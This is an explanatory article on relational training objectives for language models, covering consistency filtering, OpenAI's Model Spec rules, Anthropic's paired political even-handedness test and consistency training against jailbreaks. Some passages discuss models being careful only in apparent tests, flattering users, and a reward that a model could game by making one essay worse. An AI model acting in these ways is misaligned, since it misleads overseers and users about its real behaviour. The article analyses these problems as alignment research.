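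Training that scores one response at a time may also leave a model's confidence in competing answers inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model shouldn't give 70% confidence to one answer in one sample and 60% to a different answer in another, because the total exceeds 100%. Perfectly calibrated confidence would rule this out. Damani and colleagues found that these totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than after training on correctness alone. They measured this relation but didn't train on it.

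### Filtering, rewarding or enforcing

Pres and colleagues describe three main ways to impose a relation once developers have defined φ.

| Method | What happens to a group of answers that fails | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then fine-tune | Discarded before training | The model |
| Add a reward | Made less likely | The model |
| Enforce when generating | Discarded, and the model tries again | Only the output |

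Filtering is the simplest method and needs no reinforcement learning, but one round often isn't enough. Suppose a model answers "true" to a claim 90% of the time and "true" to its negation 70% of the time. Its two answers are consistent in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of cases. In those cases, it accepts the claim 79% of the time and the negation 21% of the time. Fine-tuning on them trains the model to reproduce these rates for each prompt separately, so its new answers are consistent 67% of the time. A second round raises this to 88% and a third to 99%, which is why Li, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the process. As with majority voting, each round reinforces what the model already favored, in this case the more likely of the two consistent pairs of answers.

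Filtering also provides no examples for prompts on which the model never succeeds. Adding φ to the reward at least penalises those failures, and trainers can adjust its weight against the ordinary objective. The drawback is having to sample new responses throughout training. Hase and Potts compared reinforcement learning with a third option, repairing failed responses by rewriting them. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on new cues, scoring 81% against about 67%. This advantage depends on how often the repair works. It nearly always worked for cues, but only 70% to 80% of the time for general questions.

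Enforcing the relation at generation time guarantees that it holds, provided φ is reliable and the model eventually produces an acceptable group of answers. In the example above, producing one would take about three attempts on average. But the software needs all the related prompts at once, and a user may ask about a claim today and its negation next month.

Training can also give better results than reasoning at answer time. In one of Akyürek and colleagues' tests, a model that generated related statements and reasoned over them before each answer checked facts with 77.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the same number of generated statements gave 85.5%, although that version started from a broader set of related claims. The fine-tuned model didn't have to generate and compare statements for every question, but its answers weren't guaranteed to be consistent.

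## What do relational objectives change in behaviour specifications?

Relational objectives let developers train a model to follow rules about how its answers compare, such as giving equally good help to people on opposite sides of a political dispute. A grader that reads one response at a time can miss violations of these rules. But the rules don't determine what each answer should be, so developers still need guidelines for individual answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published comparative rules and tests for some of them, but have disclosed little about how they train models to follow them.

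### The document and the training signal

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

A training signal favours the policies that score best under it. Those policies amount to a specification, even if nobody has written it down, and it can differ from the published one. According to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. The Model Spec also includes commitments about training intentions and limits on deployment, as OpenAI notes in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, and no score for responses could enforce those.

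The minimum-wage example shows what different signals imply. Let p again be the probability that the model tells Ana that few jobs would be lost, and q the probability that it tells Ben the same.

| Training signal | Policies with the best score |
|---|---|
| Reward "few" for both users | p = 1 and q = 1 |
| Reward any defensible answer | Every p and q |
| Penalise answers that differ | Both 1 or both 0 |
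| Match the rates | Any p and q that are equal |

Rewarding "few" sets a target for each prompt, while matching the rates only requires the model to say "few" equally often across the prompts. The rest of training determines how often that is.

Suppose the rest of training pulls p towards a and q towards b, and the developers add a relational term with weight λ:

loss = (p − a)² + (q − b)² + λ(p − q)²

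At the minimum, p + q = a + b and p − q = (a − b)/(1 + 2λ). If a is 0.9, b is 0.3 and λ is 1, the gap between the two users shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, with p at 0.7 and q at 0.5. The average stays at 0.6 whatever λ is, so the relational term doesn't correct it if the evidence on jobs supports a different average.

### Sorting the rules

Some published rules forbid something visible in a single response, and others concern a difference between responses. The table sorts examples from OpenAI and Anthropic into these two groups. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) report several of OpenAI's new rules, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes others in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Anthropic's rules come from its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

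| Rule | Developer | What one response can reveal | What takes a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a user's pregnancy out of an email to colleagues | OpenAI | Any violation | Nothing |
| Don't invent a death in the family to get a fee refunded | OpenAI | Any violation | Nothing |
| Don't offer political opinions that nobody asked for | Anthropic | Any violation | Nothing |
| Don't slant the news to suit a user's known politics | OpenAI | An obvious slant | A choice of facts that shifts with the user |
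| Make the best case for most viewpoints on request | Anthropic | A refusal | More effort for one side |
| Treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test | OpenAI | Damage done in an apparent test | More care in apparent tests than in real use |
| Don't be identifiable as conservative or liberal | Anthropic | An open declaration | A lean across many topics |
| Never leave users wondering if they would get a better answer without personalisation | OpenAI | Very little | A worse answer when the model uses what it knows about the user |

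A judge may need the whole conversation to spot a violation in one response. For example, an email that mentions a pregnancy looks harmless to a judge who doesn't know that the user shared the news in confidence.

A rule can mention two cases without being relational. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check first, but it should order cupcakes for a child's class without asking. A judge can mark each response separately because OpenAI has specified the right response to both requests.

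Flattery is harder to classify because only some of it can be detected from a single response. A judge who can tell that a short story is bad can recognise gushing praise for it as flattery. But often nobody can say exactly how much praise a story deserves, so researchers ask for feedback on the same text with and without a hint that the user likes it. Pres and colleagues cite work in which feedback became more positive with such a hint. OpenAI's rule is that a model may adopt a perspective when the user explicitly asks for it, but shouldn't infer one from what the user seems to want to hear.

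OpenAI's rule for behaviour in tests tells the model to treat side effects as real unless instructed otherwise. This sets a level of care, which rules out carelessness in both tests and real use. A rule that asked only for the same behaviour in both would allow a model to be equally careless in each. A careful response in an obvious test is still weak evidence that the model follows OpenAI's rule, because a model that is careful only in tests would give the same response.

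Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The political news example supports this. A user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies, and the bad answer opens by blaming the court's conservative majority for making the agencies' work harder. A judge could reject that answer without seeing another one. In a harder case, Democrats and Republicans would both get accurate summaries with arguments from both sides, but each group would get the stronger version of its own side's arguments.

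Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue more than OpenAI's rules of action do. Character is a tendency across many situations, so one response is usually weak evidence of it.

The wording of a rule doesn't show how a company trains its models to follow it. Infobae reports that OpenAI is exploring new methods to teach its models the values and principles in the document. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trains its models to follow any of the rules in the table by comparing responses.

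### Political even-handedness, one response at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each response separately. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model scores each response from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

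- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. Charged prompts caused more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts caused the most.

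OpenAI also writes that a model's objectivity should be "invariant to prompt slant", which is a relation between prompts. It checks this by comparing average scores across the five versions. This is useful but limited, because the overall score measures how much bias a response contains, not its direction. A model that leans slightly towards every user could get the same score on liberal and conservative prompts, and so could a model that always leans left.

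A pair of responses can also avoid all five faults and still be unfair. Suppose Ana asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the minimum-wage rise, and Ben asks for one against it. Ana gets three detailed paragraphs that cite research and answer the main objections. Ben gets a short list of accurate but general bullet points.

Both texts are polite and measured, neither presents a view as the model's own, and neither is a refusal. Both are one-sided, which is fine here because both users asked for that. A judge who sees only Ben's list might find it brief but adequate, while one who sees both texts can tell that the model gave Ana much more thorough help. Anthropic gives nearly the same contrast, three detailed paragraphs against bullet points, as an example of what should score low in its own test.

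A stricter grader could solve this case by also scoring the quality of each essay. It would then need an estimate of how good an essay on each topic could be, since an essay might be weak because there are few good arguments for its position. Reading the two essays together gives the judge a standard for what the model can do.

### The paired-prompt test

Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. In November 2025 it published an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, across 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and analysis of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

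The models are no longer current, but the results show how the test separates them.

| Model | System prompt during the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions a model receives before the conversation. Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. The table therefore compares models together with their prompts, and small differences between them mean little.

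Anthropic also measured how often the models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and refused 5% of requests. A grader can judge both from single responses, but the averages can hide unfairness. A model that refuses 5% of requests might refuse both sides equally often or refuse only conservatives, and a grader has to compare the responses within each pair to tell which.

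Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the average score in the table is about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

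The disagreements show how much the definition of the relation matters. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was clearly more persuasive. It also passed some in which one response only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude graded both kinds as failures. The two models had the same written instructions but weighted parts of them differently, so training on one model's verdicts would imply a different specification from training on the other's.

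Anthropic discusses the same difficulty in choosing its criteria. If both responses had to place a word like "although" in the same position, almost no pair would pass. If they only had to be the same length, the test would miss cases where one was worded more persuasively. The test covers mostly US politics, and it looks only at the first response in a conversation, so it could miss a bias that develops as a user reveals more.

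### Training on even-handedness

The paired test is an evaluation. For training, Anthropic describes a different method called character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards Claude for responses that are closer to written traits, such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". As described, this reward depends on how well a response fits a trait, not on how Claude answered the opposing request. Anthropic does not say in its account of the test whether it also trains on the paired scores.

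Pointwise training of this kind may still produce even-handed behaviour, and Claude's scores are consistent with that. But the scores don't show that character training caused the behaviour, because Anthropic doesn't report results for a version of the model without that training, and the system prompt also contributed.

If developers did use the paired score as a reward, they would have to prevent the model from making both answers equally bad. Suppose a grader gives Ana's essay 8 out of 10 and Ben's 5, and the total reward is

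quality of Ana's essay + quality of Ben's essay − λ × (the gap between them)

Improving Ben's essay by one point raises the reward by 1 + λ. Making Ana's essay one point worse lowers total quality by 1 but reduces the penalty by λ, so it raises the reward whenever λ is above 1. With λ = 2, the original pair scores 13 − 6 = 7, while two essays of quality 5 score 10. Two essays of quality 8 would score 16, but if the model can't yet write a better essay for Ben, training may produce a worse one for Ana instead. Keeping λ below 1 removes this incentive. Anthropic's criterion also gives some protection, since it requires helpful responses to both prompts.

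Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one user asks for evidence that childhood vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, an honest model can't support both answers equally strongly. Anthropic's guidelines allow for this by calling for accuracy on every topic and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But somebody has to decide which topics lack consensus and which two requests count as opposites. A paired objective still depends on these judgements, since they determine which pairs go into the training data. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable.

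### When the guidelines change

Developers revise their guidelines often. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026, two months before the reorganisation, and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style in October. A training set of finished answers doesn't change with the guidelines, so a model trained on it still learns the policy the developer has abandoned. Irpan and colleagues call this specification staleness.

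They argue that consistency training solves the problem by design. Suppose a developer decides that refusals should be shorter and should suggest a safe alternative. With stored answers, somebody would have to rewrite every refusal in the jailbreak data. With bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer would:

1. train the model to refuse plain harmful requests in the new way
2. sample its new refusals to those plain requests
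3. discard any responses that break the guidelines
4. train the model to give the remaining refusals when the same requests come disguised as jailbreaks.

Nobody has to write new answers to the disguised requests, but the developer does have to generate new samples, because last year's are as outdated as any other stored answers.

The reasoning is sound, but Irpan and colleagues did not test it by changing a guideline and checking whether the behaviour on cued prompts changed to match. The nearest evidence is that training on old GPT-3.5 Turbo answers damaged general ability. But those answers followed outdated guidelines and also came from a much weaker model, so the result can't show how much each contributed to the damage.

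The method also depends on the model behaving well on clean prompts. If the model follows the new guideline on only 90% of plain requests, perfect consistency without filtering would mean it also follows the guideline on only 90% of disguised ones. This is why step 3 includes a filter, which Irpan and colleagues also used in their jailbreak experiments.

That filter is part of the specification, and it can go out of date. Suppose the old guidelines told the model to refuse all questions about picking locks, and the new ones allow the model to answer them. A filter that still keeps only refusals would discard the new, correct answers and leave only the old refusals for training.

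Consistency training can follow a change in what the model should say, but not a change in which prompts should get the same answer. Infobae reports that the August update added clarifications about conversations with teenagers. A developer's training pairs might have treated "I'm 15" as an irrelevant cue, so that the model learned to give the same answer with and without it. If new guidelines call for different answers to teenagers on some subjects, fresh samples won't help, because the pairs enforce a relation that is now wrong.

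### The same answer within a group

Some differences between users should change a model's answer. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values. Pres and colleagues express one form of it as two relations. Let g be a group of users who share a set of preferences, and let C_g be the principles that apply to that group.

- Within a group, two responses to the same request should agree on whatever matters for the task, and both should satisfy C_g.
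- Between groups, each response should satisfy the principles of its own user's group. If the two sets of principles call for different behaviour, neither response should satisfy the other group's principles.

Some users who ask whether to pay off a mortgage or buy shares have said that debt worries them, and others have said that they are comfortable with it. The model is allowed to recommend paying off the mortgage to 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. The within-group relation fails if, among the users who worry about debt, the model recommends this to 95% of women and 70% of men in the same financial position.

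A grader who has both sets of principles can check the rule between groups one response at a time. For example, they can check the answer to a user who worries about debt without seeing the answer to anyone else. Developers could therefore train this part with a pointwise reward. Only agreement within a group is strictly relational, and it matters most where the principles allow several answers.

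The rule between groups can also penalise an answer that suits both groups. For example, both might be satisfied with advice to pay off part of the mortgage and invest the rest. If the developers have classified the question as one on which the groups' principles call for different behaviour, the model loses reward for giving that advice to either group. Pres and colleagues reasonably want to avoid a model that gives everyone an average answer, but the classification has to allow for answers that both groups would accept.

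This form of pluralism is possible only when each user can get a separate answer. If one answer must serve everyone, developers face the same conflicts between groups that arise in voting.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Somebody has to sort users into groups and decide which of their other features to ignore. Pres and colleagues want users to state their preferences or consent to the classification, and they rule out inferring a group from protected attributes such as race. For features that should make no difference, they give a separate relation. If b and b′ are two backgrounds and q is the same question, the model should satisfy

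P(· | b, q) ≈ P(· | b′, q)

This applies only where the background has no bearing on the task. A user's sex is irrelevant to a tax calculation but can matter for a drug dose. Pres and colleagues suggest that language models could judge many of these relations, which would make it practical to build large training sets. The judging model's classifications of what is relevant would then become part of the implied specification, even if the written one doesn't include them.

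The companies divide this authority between several parties. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. Anthropic lets developers who use its interface configure Claude to reflect their own values, subject to its usage policy. A training set that demanded the same answer whenever two users differed would remove some of the choices that these rules give them. To follow OpenAI's rules, the pairs would have to distinguish between several kinds of difference:

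| Difference between two prompts | Relation that fits OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| One user has mentioned being a Democrat | Same balance in political coverage |
| One user asks for a Democratic perspective | Coverage may differ |
| The users differ in language, culture or taste | Style may differ |
| One user has said that predictable hours matter | Advice on job offers may differ, with the assumption made visible |

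The last row makes the clause easier to enforce. If the model writes that it ranked one offer first because the user values predictable hours, the user can see the influence and correct it. Without that sentence, detecting the influence would require comparing the answer with one from a model that wasn't given the preference.

### The case for different answers

Treating every user identically can be harmful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation includes a note about the user's severe peanut allergy. A model that handled this request as it would anyone else's would place the order without mentioning peanuts. OpenAI wants the model to point out the earlier note and ask whether to add one to the new order.

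People also differ in which answers they like. Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated users' preferences and tested software that chooses among responses from several models. The baseline always used the model with the highest average appeal. Choosing a response using the prompt alone was predicted to beat this baseline in 54% of comparisons, and using both the prompt and the user's preferences was predicted to beat it in 65%. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from using the user's preferences, although the personalised choices came from models with lower average benchmark scores.

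Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as choosing among models. This is encouraging for Pres and colleagues' approach because it suggests much of the benefit is available when the preferences are explicit.

However, a win rate measures which response a user is expected to prefer, and many users prefer to hear that they are right. If Ana likes answers that support her campaign, an answer slanted in her favour would count as successful personalisation. The 65% figure is good evidence that tastes differ, but it can't show how much of that variation a developer should allow.

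OpenAI's rule on personalisation suggests a relation that permits variation without rewarding all of it. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, so the answer that uses their history must be at least as good as the one that doesn't. In the form used by Pres and colleagues, with Q as a judge's score for quality, this would be

φ = 1[Q(personalised answer) ≥ Q(plain answer)] − 1

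The personalised and plain answers can differ in any way, provided the personalised one isn't worse. Q would have to measure accuracy and usefulness as well as the user's approval, or flattery would pass. The plain answer would also have to stay fixed during training, since the model could otherwise satisfy the relation by making its plain answers worse.
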